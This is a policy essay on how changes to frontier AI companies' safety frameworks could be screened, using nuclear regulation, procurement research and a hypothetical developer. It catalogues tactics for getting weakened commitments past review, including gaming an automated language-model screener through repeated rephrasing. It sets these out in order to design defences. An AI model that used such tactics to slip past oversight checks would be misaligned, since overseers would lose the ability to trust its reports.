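Section 50.59, the nuclear screening rule, protects the plant as the safety report describes it, so it protects less when the report describes less. In NEI's valve example, removing the lock needs an evaluation because the report specifies "locked closed". If the licensee first shortened that description to "closed", it could then remove the lock without contradicting the report, and the removal might screen out. Shortening the description doesn't alter any equipment or procedure, so it isn't a "change" under 50.59.

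The amount of detail in safety reports differs between plants for historical reasons too. NRC's *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000) describes "a wide variation" in how much information the reports contained, so two plants with identical valves could need different reviews.

After problems at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC wanted clearer guidance on keeping safety reports up to date. The industry responded with a guide called NEI 98-03. In *Proposed Guidance for Updated Final Safety Analysis Reports*, Travers (1999) explained to the commissioners how an optional appendix would let licensees simplify their reports by removing excessive detail, replacing detailed drawings with simplified ones, and deleting obsolete or redundant information. Licensees had to keep what the regulations required, including the design bases, operating limits and safety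 analyses, in enough detail for a reader to understand them. They were also supposed to tell the NRC what they had removed and why.

These conditions should protect the report's four-hour interval between operators' rounds, because a safety analysis assumes it. They are less certain to protect the lock on the valve, since a licensee might argue that only the closed position matters.

Travers also found that licensees could read the appendix as allowing them to remove information about equipment important to risk, as long as no rule specifically required it. The NRC's staff and NEI discussed adding a sentence to rule out that use, but the restriction would have been voluntary. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, voted to issue the draft guidance for comment but, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), thought the legal test for forcing a licensee to keep such information was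 "too high a threshold to be of much practical utility". She wanted the staff to monitor the problem and consider writing retention criteria into the regulations. The agency later endorsed a revised version of the guide in *Regulatory Guide 1.181*.

For newer reactors, the NRC can certify a standard design in advance. Its certification rules, in part 52 of its regulations, sort the design information by how hard it is to change:

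- Tier 1 contains the main features of the design and the tests that show a builder has followed it. A plant needs an exemption from the NRC to depart from it.
- Tier 2 contains the detailed description. A plant can depart from it without prior approval if the change passes criteria much like those in 50.59.
- Tier 2* (pronounced "two star") marks details within Tier 2 that need approval first, such as limits on how long fuel stays in use. Some of these restrictions lapse once the plant reaches full power.

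The tiers let a designer write down many details without making them all equally hard to change. In Tarnfield's framework, Tier 1 could contain the promise not to release a dangerous model without an outside reviewer's confirmation. The 50-task threshold and the 20 days could go in Tier 2*, and the format of the test files in Tier 2. Somebody other than Tarnfield would have to sort the provisions, since the company would prefer to put most of them in Tier 2.

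### Why a stricter test can produce vaguer promises

Suppose a precise promise is worth *B* to Tarnfield because customers and regulators trust it more. Let *q* be the chance that the company will later want to loosen the promise, and *R* the cost of taking that change through full review, including delay and bad publicity. If a vague promise brings no benefit and no cost, Tarnfield gains from being precise only if

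*B* > *q* × *R*

Take *B* = 10 and *q* = 0.5. If a review costs 10, the precise promise is worth 10 − 5 = 5, and Tarnfield makes it. If a review costs 30, the precise promise is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and Tarnfield writes a vague one. The break-even cost is 20. A regulator who triples the cost of review to deter weakenings may therefore get a framework with no promises precise enough to weaken.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what a test's designer can change. The designer could make reviews less burdensome when the developer has good evidence for a correction. The designer could also add a penalty *V* for vagueness, so that the developer does better by being precise if *B* + *V* > *q* × *R*. With the burden of a review set at 30, *V* would have to exceed 5.

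Economists know a similar problem as the ratchet effect. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). In planned economies, a factory that beat its target one year usually got a higher target the next, so its managers had a reason to hold back. In a simple version of his model, managers earn a bonus *b* for each unit above the target, planners add a share *λ* of any surplus to the next target, and managers discount future income at a rate *r*. The lasting value of one extra unit is then

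*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

With a bonus of $100 per unit, a discount rate of 10% and half of any surplus added to the next target, the extra unit is worth only about $17 to the managers. They receive $100 now, but their target is half a unit higher next year, a quarter of a unit the year after, and so on.

A screening test similarly turns this year's promise into next year's minimum. But factory managers have to produce less to keep their targets low, whereas Tarnfield can keep giving its reviewer 20 days without promising to. As long as the test covers only the text, the ratchet makes promises vaguer but doesn't necessarily make the company's conduct worse.

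### Four ways to pin down a vague commitment

Suppose Tarnfield has promised only "appropriate outside input". It gave reviewers 20, 24 and 18 days with its first three models and now plans a phone call for the fourth.

| Design | Does it catch the phone call? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content rule | It would have rejected the promise in the first version | A developer can be exact about something unimportant |
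| Reading ambiguity against the developer | Only if a phone call is clearly not "appropriate" | Some words have no obvious strictest reading |
| Past practice as the baseline | Yes | It discourages a developer from doing more than it promised |
| Test cases agreed in advance | Yes, if one of them covers very short reviews | It misses cases that nobody foresaw |

A minimum content rule would require each commitment to state what the developer measures, what level matters, what happens at that level, who decides and by when. A reviewer can apply the rule to a first version because it doesn't depend on comparison with an earlier text. Stelling and colleagues already score frameworks this way and publish their reasons for each of the 65 criteria. Developers could start from a template such as METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which offers example language for a hypothetical company.

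The rule must require definite answers, because a developer can cover every required topic without committing to much. xAI's 2026 framework has a section on accepting risks, as the EU code expects, but doesn't say at what level a risk becomes unacceptable. Requiring a number isn't enough either, since the MASK limit was clear but would have let through a model that lied almost half the time.

Reading an unclear promise against the developer works best when there are two distinct readings. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI admitted that its wording was ambiguous, so under this rule it would have had to apply the extra safeguards until a review settled the meaning. The rule is much less useful for a word like "substantial". If Tarnfield promises outside review when a model completes "a substantial share" of 200 tasks, a critic could argue for 40 tasks, or 20, or five, and the rule gives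 no reason to stop at any of them.

The third design compares the developer's conduct with its past conduct. American labour arbitrators do this when a union contract is unclear and the employer has long followed a consistent practice. If the baseline is the shortest of Tarnfield's last three reviews, 18 days, then the phone call goes to full review even though the text hasn't changed.

But this design extends the ratchet from the company's promises to its conduct. If every generous review raised the baseline, Tarnfield would have a reason to stop at 18 days even when a model deserved 24. Using the shortest of three reviews reduces the problem, since a single long review then has no effect. But Tarnfield could then give every later reviewer only 18 days without facing a full review. Outsiders can apply the design only if the developer publishes what it did for each model, and the design can't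 help with the first model, which has no past practice.

With agreed test cases, the developer publishes its answers to concrete questions along with the framework. Tarnfield might have to say whether it could release a model after a three-day review with no written findings. OpenAI might have had to say whether a model with high cyber ability and unmeasured autonomy needs safeguards against misalignment. Answering "no" would have been less protective, but readers could have objected before the company had a finished model to release. A developer that later changes an answer has to change a published text, so an ordinary comparison will show the change.

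Agreed cases are probably the best remedy for a vague first version, because they create a definite baseline without requiring a threshold that covers every model. Outsiders should write most of the questions, since a developer would be tempted to choose easy ones.

### Were precise thresholds premature?

Developers argue that the science is not yet mature enough for exact commitments. Microsoft describes its framework as a set of processes that can use better evaluations "as they mature". Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

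Considerable evidence supports this view. xAI chose a precise limit that was barely related to its most serious risks. Anthropic's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one looked exact, but readers interpreted it in two incompatible ways. A badly chosen number can also do harm by holding back harmless models or allowing dangerous ones through.

But the argument applies to only some of the vague wording. A company doesn't need better science to name the committee that approves a release, or to promise that it "will" update a safety case when testers find a hole in the safeguards. It may have organisational reasons to avoid such commitments, but it should give those reasons instead of citing the state of the science.

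Vague wording also hasn't reliably become more precise as the science developed. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind listed greater precision in modelling risks as future work. It then removed the "2x" and had not restored it more than a year later. However, version 3.1 added a glossary and a lower tier of thresholds for less extreme risks, and the company may use exact figures internally.

Provisional numbers would meet most of the developers' objection. Tarnfield could publish its threshold as "50 tasks, provisional until 1 June" and qualify for a quick, inexpensive review if new test results showed that 50 was wrong. Making honest corrections easier would make precise promises more attractive. If Tarnfield did nothing by 1 June, the threshold would stay at 50 and any later change would face the ordinary test. Each threshold should get only one such review, or the company could keep all its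 numbers provisional forever.

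## Which combination of test designs resists all five tactics, and at what cost?

No single design resists all five tactics. Resisting them all requires combining a commitment register that keeps the original wording, an outside screener who applies the case test, a version lock, a notice period, and test cases that the developer answers when it first publishes a commitment. Random audits of the changes that pass would help keep the screener honest. For a major revision, the work might take a small team a few weeks. Delay could be a bigger burden on the developer than this work, and some developers might respond by promising less.

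In the table, "stops" means that the developer gains nothing from the tactic when the design is properly applied. "Hinders" means that the design makes the tactic slower, riskier or easier to spot.

| Design | Splitting | Relabelling | Moving | Timing | Vague baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | Hinders: reviewers see every cut, but each looks small | No effect: the label decides what counts as a cut | No effect: later edits happen elsewhere | Hinders: review must come before release | No effect: no words change |
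| Fixed original baseline | Stops: small cuts add up | Hinders: the original words stay in view | Hinders: the missing text shows | No effect: one late change can fit the tolerance | No effect: the original is vague too |
| Register of all documents | Hinders: it records each cut | No effect: an entry can keep its number and lose its force | Stops: the test follows the entry | No effect: it sets no dates | No effect: it records the vague words |
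| Case test on an unlabelled redline | Hinders: it finds each cut, but not the total | Stops: outcomes count, not headings | Hinders: a deletion shows, but later edits don't | No effect: it ignores dates | Hinders: it catches only later losses of precision |
| Notice period | No effect, and may encourage it | Hinders: outsiders can object in time | Hinders: outsiders can ask where the text went | Hinders: an early planner can wait it out | No effect: there is nothing to announce |
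| Version lock | Hinders: cuts help only later models | Hinders: same reason | Hinders, if it covers both documents | Stops, for models already in training | No effect: the developer can reinterpret locked words |
| Test cases agreed in advance | No effect: a small cut may change no answer | Hinders: a changed answer exposes the label | No effect, unless the answers move too | No effect: the developer can change an answer late | Stops, for the cases that somebody foresaw |
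| Random audit of passed changes | No effect: each small cut passed correctly | Hinders: the sample may include the change | Hinders: same reason | No effect: it comes after the release | No effect: nobody screened anything |

### How the designs affect one another

A fixed baseline helps little if the original promise was vague. If the first version of Tarnfield's framework had required outside review for "a substantial share" of the 200 tasks, reviewing either 50 or 80 could have satisfied it, and a screener who compared the tenth version with the first would have found no weakening. The developer therefore has to answer the test cases before anybody fixes the baseline.

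A register fails if the developer can reword its entries freely. Tarnfield could keep entry 14 but replace the reviewer's written confirmation with a consultation. The register would still look complete because no entry number would be missing. The register should show each entry's original wording beside the current text, and any edit to an entry should go through the case test.

Notice periods can encourage developers to split a large change into small ones. Suppose changes within the tolerance take effect immediately and larger ones wait 30 days. Tarnfield would then wait 30 days to raise its threshold by 15 tasks in one step, but could make the same change in three days by raising it five tasks a day. If every weakening has to wait, splitting saves no time. The screener should also add up all pending changes to the same commitment, or Tarnfield could publish three small notices in one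 week and have each judged separately.

A version lock has to cover the whole register. If it froze only the framework, Tarnfield could edit its handbook to cut the reviewer's access from 20 days to five and apply the shorter period to a model already in training. The lock makes notice less important for promises about a particular model, but notice still matters for other promises, such as how often the company publishes a risk report.

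### One revision against three tests

Suppose Tarnfield has raised its threshold once, from 50 tasks to 55. Its framework promises "appropriate security" for every frontier model. Until now, Tarnfield has met that promise by requiring two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights. Its new model completes 57 tasks and began training when the threshold was still 50.

On Monday, Tarnfield publishes a revision that makes three changes:

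- It raises the threshold from 55 tasks to 60.
- Under the heading "Clarified the reviewer's role", it replaces written confirmation that the safeguards work with "following consultation with an outside reviewer".
- It moves the promise to repeat the test every three months, word for word, to a monitoring handbook. A month later, staff will change three months to 12.

On the same day, Tarnfield starts letting a single employee copy the weights, which requires no change to the text. On Friday, it releases the model without outside review.

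In the first test, Tarnfield's original, its own staff compare the framework with the previous version and let through wording changes and rises of up to five tasks. In the second, staff keep the five-task tolerance but compare every commitment, in any document, with its first version, as recorded in a register. In the third, an outside screener uses the same register and baseline and applies the case test to an unlabelled redline. Changes that weaken a commitment wait 30 days, and each model stays under the rules in force when its training began.

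| Tactic | Self-screen against the last version | Stricter self-screen | Independent screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the rise in the threshold | Missed: the latest rise is five | Caught: the total rise is ten | Caught |
| Relabelling the reviewer's role | Missed: staff accept the heading | Uncertain: staff still judge the wording | Caught: a reviewer who refuses to confirm no longer blocks a release |
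| Moving the three-month retest | Missed | Caught when staff edit the handbook | Caught when staff edit the handbook |
| Timing the revision | Missed | Uncertain: Tarnfield's own reviewers could approve it by Friday | Caught: the 50-task threshold still applies |
| Using the vague security promise | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The first test catches none of the five, and Tarnfield could truthfully announce that it had screened its revision and found nothing that needed review. The second catches two for certain. The third catches four but misses the security change, because the word "appropriate" still covers it.

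Agreed test cases would fill that gap. When Tarnfield first promised appropriate security, it might have had to say whether one employee acting alone could copy the weights. If it had answered "no", it would now have to either violate that published answer or change it, and the screener would see the change.

Even if Tarnfield is honest and 60 is the better threshold, the third test still makes a harmless model wait 20 working days for an outside reviewer, unless a full review approves an exception sooner.

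### How much work would reviewers have?

Under zero tolerance, every weakened, removed or relocated commitment goes to full review, where reviewers may still approve it. Zhu counts 56 such commitments in Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0, six in Google DeepMind's move from 3.0 to 3.1, and a median of 14 across the twelve revisions. Full review would have received 23 items from Google DeepMind's two revisions in just over 14 months, and 43 from xAI's four in less than 17 months.

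Nobody has measured how long such reviews take. If two people each spend four hours on an item, reviewing Anthropic's revision would take 448 hours of work, or just under three weeks for a team of four. Reviewing Google DeepMind's would take 48 hours. Reviewers could save time by reviewing related changes together, since the 392 material changes in the eight revisions with a developer's account were in only 170 sections.

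Screening would probably save less work for AI developers than it does for nuclear plants. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, slides hosted by the NRC, Bradley Fox gives a rough ratio for the work under 50.59 of 100 applicability checks to ten screenings to one full evaluation. Fox's company, Nuclearn, sells AI tools to the nuclear industry. In Zhu's data, 230 of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions (43%) would have gone to review. Many of those revisions were extensive rewrites, for which a developer might as well skip the screening and review everything. Screening is more useful for revisions like Anthropic's version 3.1, which weakened only four of the earlier commitments.

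Some escalations would be false alarms. Zhu found 54 changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another, and some of these may have been improvements overall. But the 54 also include Meta's switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so a test that let mixed changes pass would miss an obvious candidate for review.

Heavy review can also discourage useful activity, as research on government purchasing shows. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, Carril (2021) studied American federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Officials could award smaller contracts by a simple procedure, but had to follow many more rules above a threshold, which rose from $100,000 to $150,000 for the 2011 fiscal year. Carril estimates that raising the threshold led to more than 4,000 additional contracts a year, worth $546 million, so the heavier rules had apparently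 been deterring those purchases. Contracts under the heavier rules also had more delays and cost overruns, and Carril argues that differences between the contracts are unlikely to explain most of this.

In Carril's model, the poor results come from the rules' effect on honest officials, who handled over 82% of the purchases by the model's estimate. Strict rules help more where more officials are wasteful or corrupt. AI developers have a direct commercial interest in looser commitments, so the case for strict rules may be stronger for them. Even so, the research is a reason to let developers strengthen their commitments without review and to make well-supported corrections quick.

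A strict test also takes more work to apply to a developer that promises more. Zhu traced 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and 17 in Naver's first framework, so a screener would have about four times as many to check at Anthropic. A developer could reduce that work by publishing a shorter framework. Smaller companies could withdraw theirs, because California requires only large frontier developers to publish one, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Williams and Freund expect today's frameworks to become outdated as AI advances, so a test that made developers reluctant to revise could leave bad rules in place.

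### Who should answer the questions?

The staff who wrote a revision know best what they meant by it, but they also want it to pass. In procurement, officials can also influence which side of a line their own decisions fall on. Carril found a spike in contracts just below the American threshold and a sharp drop just above it. Several checks indicated that officials had mostly made purchases smaller to stay under the threshold, which the rules allowed, rather than splitting large contracts.

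Other countries have similar patterns. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which companies could compete for contracts below certain values. Contracts then bunched just below the new thresholds, especially in construction and services. Behaviour around a threshold can also depend on who applies it. In Italy, *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found substantial manipulation by administrations under appointed officials, but not by those under elected ones.

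Bunching doesn't prove corruption. A VoxEU column on the Italian research suggests that avoiding very strict rules might sometimes improve the quality of purchases, even if it also allows abuse. An AI developer might likewise keep a correction small out of caution.

Researchers detected these patterns in large sets of contracts. AI developers have published only 19 numbered revisions that anyone can compare, too few for the same methods. A test with a numerical tolerance would gradually produce better data. If Tarnfield's rises were equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five tasks, there would be about a 0.2% chance that at least five of the six rises were exactly five tasks. That result would justify a closer look, though people often choose round numbers for innocent reasons.

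An outside screener has less reason than the developer to let a change through. Comparing texts requires little confidential access, so it should be easier to hand to an outsider than testing a model. But an outsider may want to please a developer that pays them and can replace them. The screener should therefore not have helped draft the framework, and the developer should not be able to choose the test cases or dismiss the screener during a review.

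### Will the new White House auditors check revisions?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September and are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. None of the four, as Mascellino describes them, includes checking revisions to safety policies.

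The deadlines that the companies agreed to in December don't add that task. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", and the board committee will review compliance with the accord. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Desai (2026) rightly objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may do the work or what independence requires, though Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and could benefit from stricter rules on qualifications.

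An auditor could confirm that every control works and still miss a weakened policy. Zhu warns that an auditor who reads only the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". If Tarnfield changes its retests from every three months to every 12, such an auditor will look for one test a year and find it.

The companies could extend their auditors' contracts to cover policy revisions. The minimum internal standards they have promised by 31 January 2027 would be a good place to start, because an auditor could record the first version and compare every later one with it. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the state's SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors to check their compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the audit industry time to grow.

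### Can a language model do the screening?

A language model could compare two long documents in minutes, but it may apply the wrong screening questions. Fox asked Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, to do a 50.59 screening for a nuclear plant that had missed a scheduled test of its turbine valves. The model listed four screening questions. By Fox's account, the industry guide has only two, and the model had mixed up stages of the process. Somebody who didn't know the guide could have mistaken its answer for a competent one.

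Fox's remedy is to break the work into small tasks and assign one AI agent to challenge the others' conclusions. Even the applicability check takes more than 20 steps and 80 model calls. Fox considers screening by such a system "deployable today", but thinks AI still struggles to match engineers' rigour in full evaluations. Fox has a product to sell and reports no error rates. On the other hand, Opus 4.1 is well behind the best current models.

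For AI frameworks, a screener can avoid this mistake by giving the model the questions. The two outside models that checked Zhu's coding worked from written rules, and they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material but much less on whether the developer had announced a change. A screener who works from a redline doesn't need to judge whether a change was announced.

Coding is less reliable for difficult passages. When Zhu had fresh copies of a model recode the 249 disputed entries, they matched Zhu's decision about what had happened to the commitment (such as whether it was weaker, stronger or gone) in 83% of cases. Some of the agreement may reflect shared tendencies, since all the models were versions of Claude.

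None of the developers in Zhu's study knew that a model would judge its wording. A developer facing an automated screener could try different phrasings on the same model until a weakening passed. To reduce that risk, the screener could use models from two companies other than the developer under review and keep some test cases secret. A person should decide any case on which the models disagree. When a revision is as short as Anthropic's version 3.1, which altered 15 passages, a person can simply read every change.

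### Random audits of the changes that pass

Whoever does the screening, somebody else should check a sample of the changes that passed. If *N* changes passed, *k* of them wrongly, and an auditor checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one mistake is

*p* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose Tarnfield passed 40 changes and the auditor checks ten. If four were wrong, the auditor has a 70% chance of finding at least one. If only one was wrong, the chance is 25%, and raising it to 90% would mean checking 36 of the 40. Random sampling is therefore better at finding careless screening than a single hidden weakening. The auditor should check every change to a commitment that can stop a release and sample the rest.

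Zhu's spot-check was too small to estimate the error rate precisely. Zhu found one error in 45 codes and accepted 466 codes on that basis. At that rate, about ten of the 466 would be wrong, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about two to 54. Later checks led Zhu to change 43 codes for what had happened to a commitment and 125 for whether the developer had announced it. Some were in entries that Zhu had already reviewed individually, so Zhu's own second look had missed them too.

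The auditor should draw the sample only after the developer has filed its classifications, and should include passages the developer listed as unchanged. A single mistake is a reason to check more, though it doesn't prove bad faith. According to Williams and Freund, a third party already reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. Anthropic could add such a sample to that review.

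### Would the penalties deter anyone?

Let *G* be what a developer gains from getting a weakening past the test, *p* the chance that somebody catches it and imposes a penalty, and *F* the size of that penalty. A developer that cares only about money is deterred if

*p* × *F* > *G*

California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. Lawmakers lowered the cap from $10 million, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis. If the chance of detection is 25%, as for the single hidden weakening above, a $1 million fine deters only gains below $250,000. If releasing a model a month early is worth $10 million to Tarnfield, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to deter it at the same detection rate.

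Fines based on a model's computing cost might not be enough either. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have set fines of up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. With a 25% chance of detection, those fines would deter violations that gain the developer up to $2.5 million and $7.5 million, respectively. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have raised the chance of detection.

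A larger fine would still not apply to most of the five tactics. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A developer can split a weakening, move a commitment, choose a convenient date or write a vague promise without doing any of these. *p* would be above zero only if the law required the screening test itself, or if the developer put the test in its framework, where breaking it would count as a violation.

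Bad publicity adds to the penalty, but it can also hurt developers that are open about their changes. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic after it openly dropped its commitment to pause. A developer that expects the same reaction has more reason to make a similar change quietly.

A test's designer can also reduce *G*. With a version lock, a late change gains the developer nothing for the model about to be released, so even a small fine could deter that tactic. Later models would still benefit from the higher threshold, but by then the screener would have had months to find the change.
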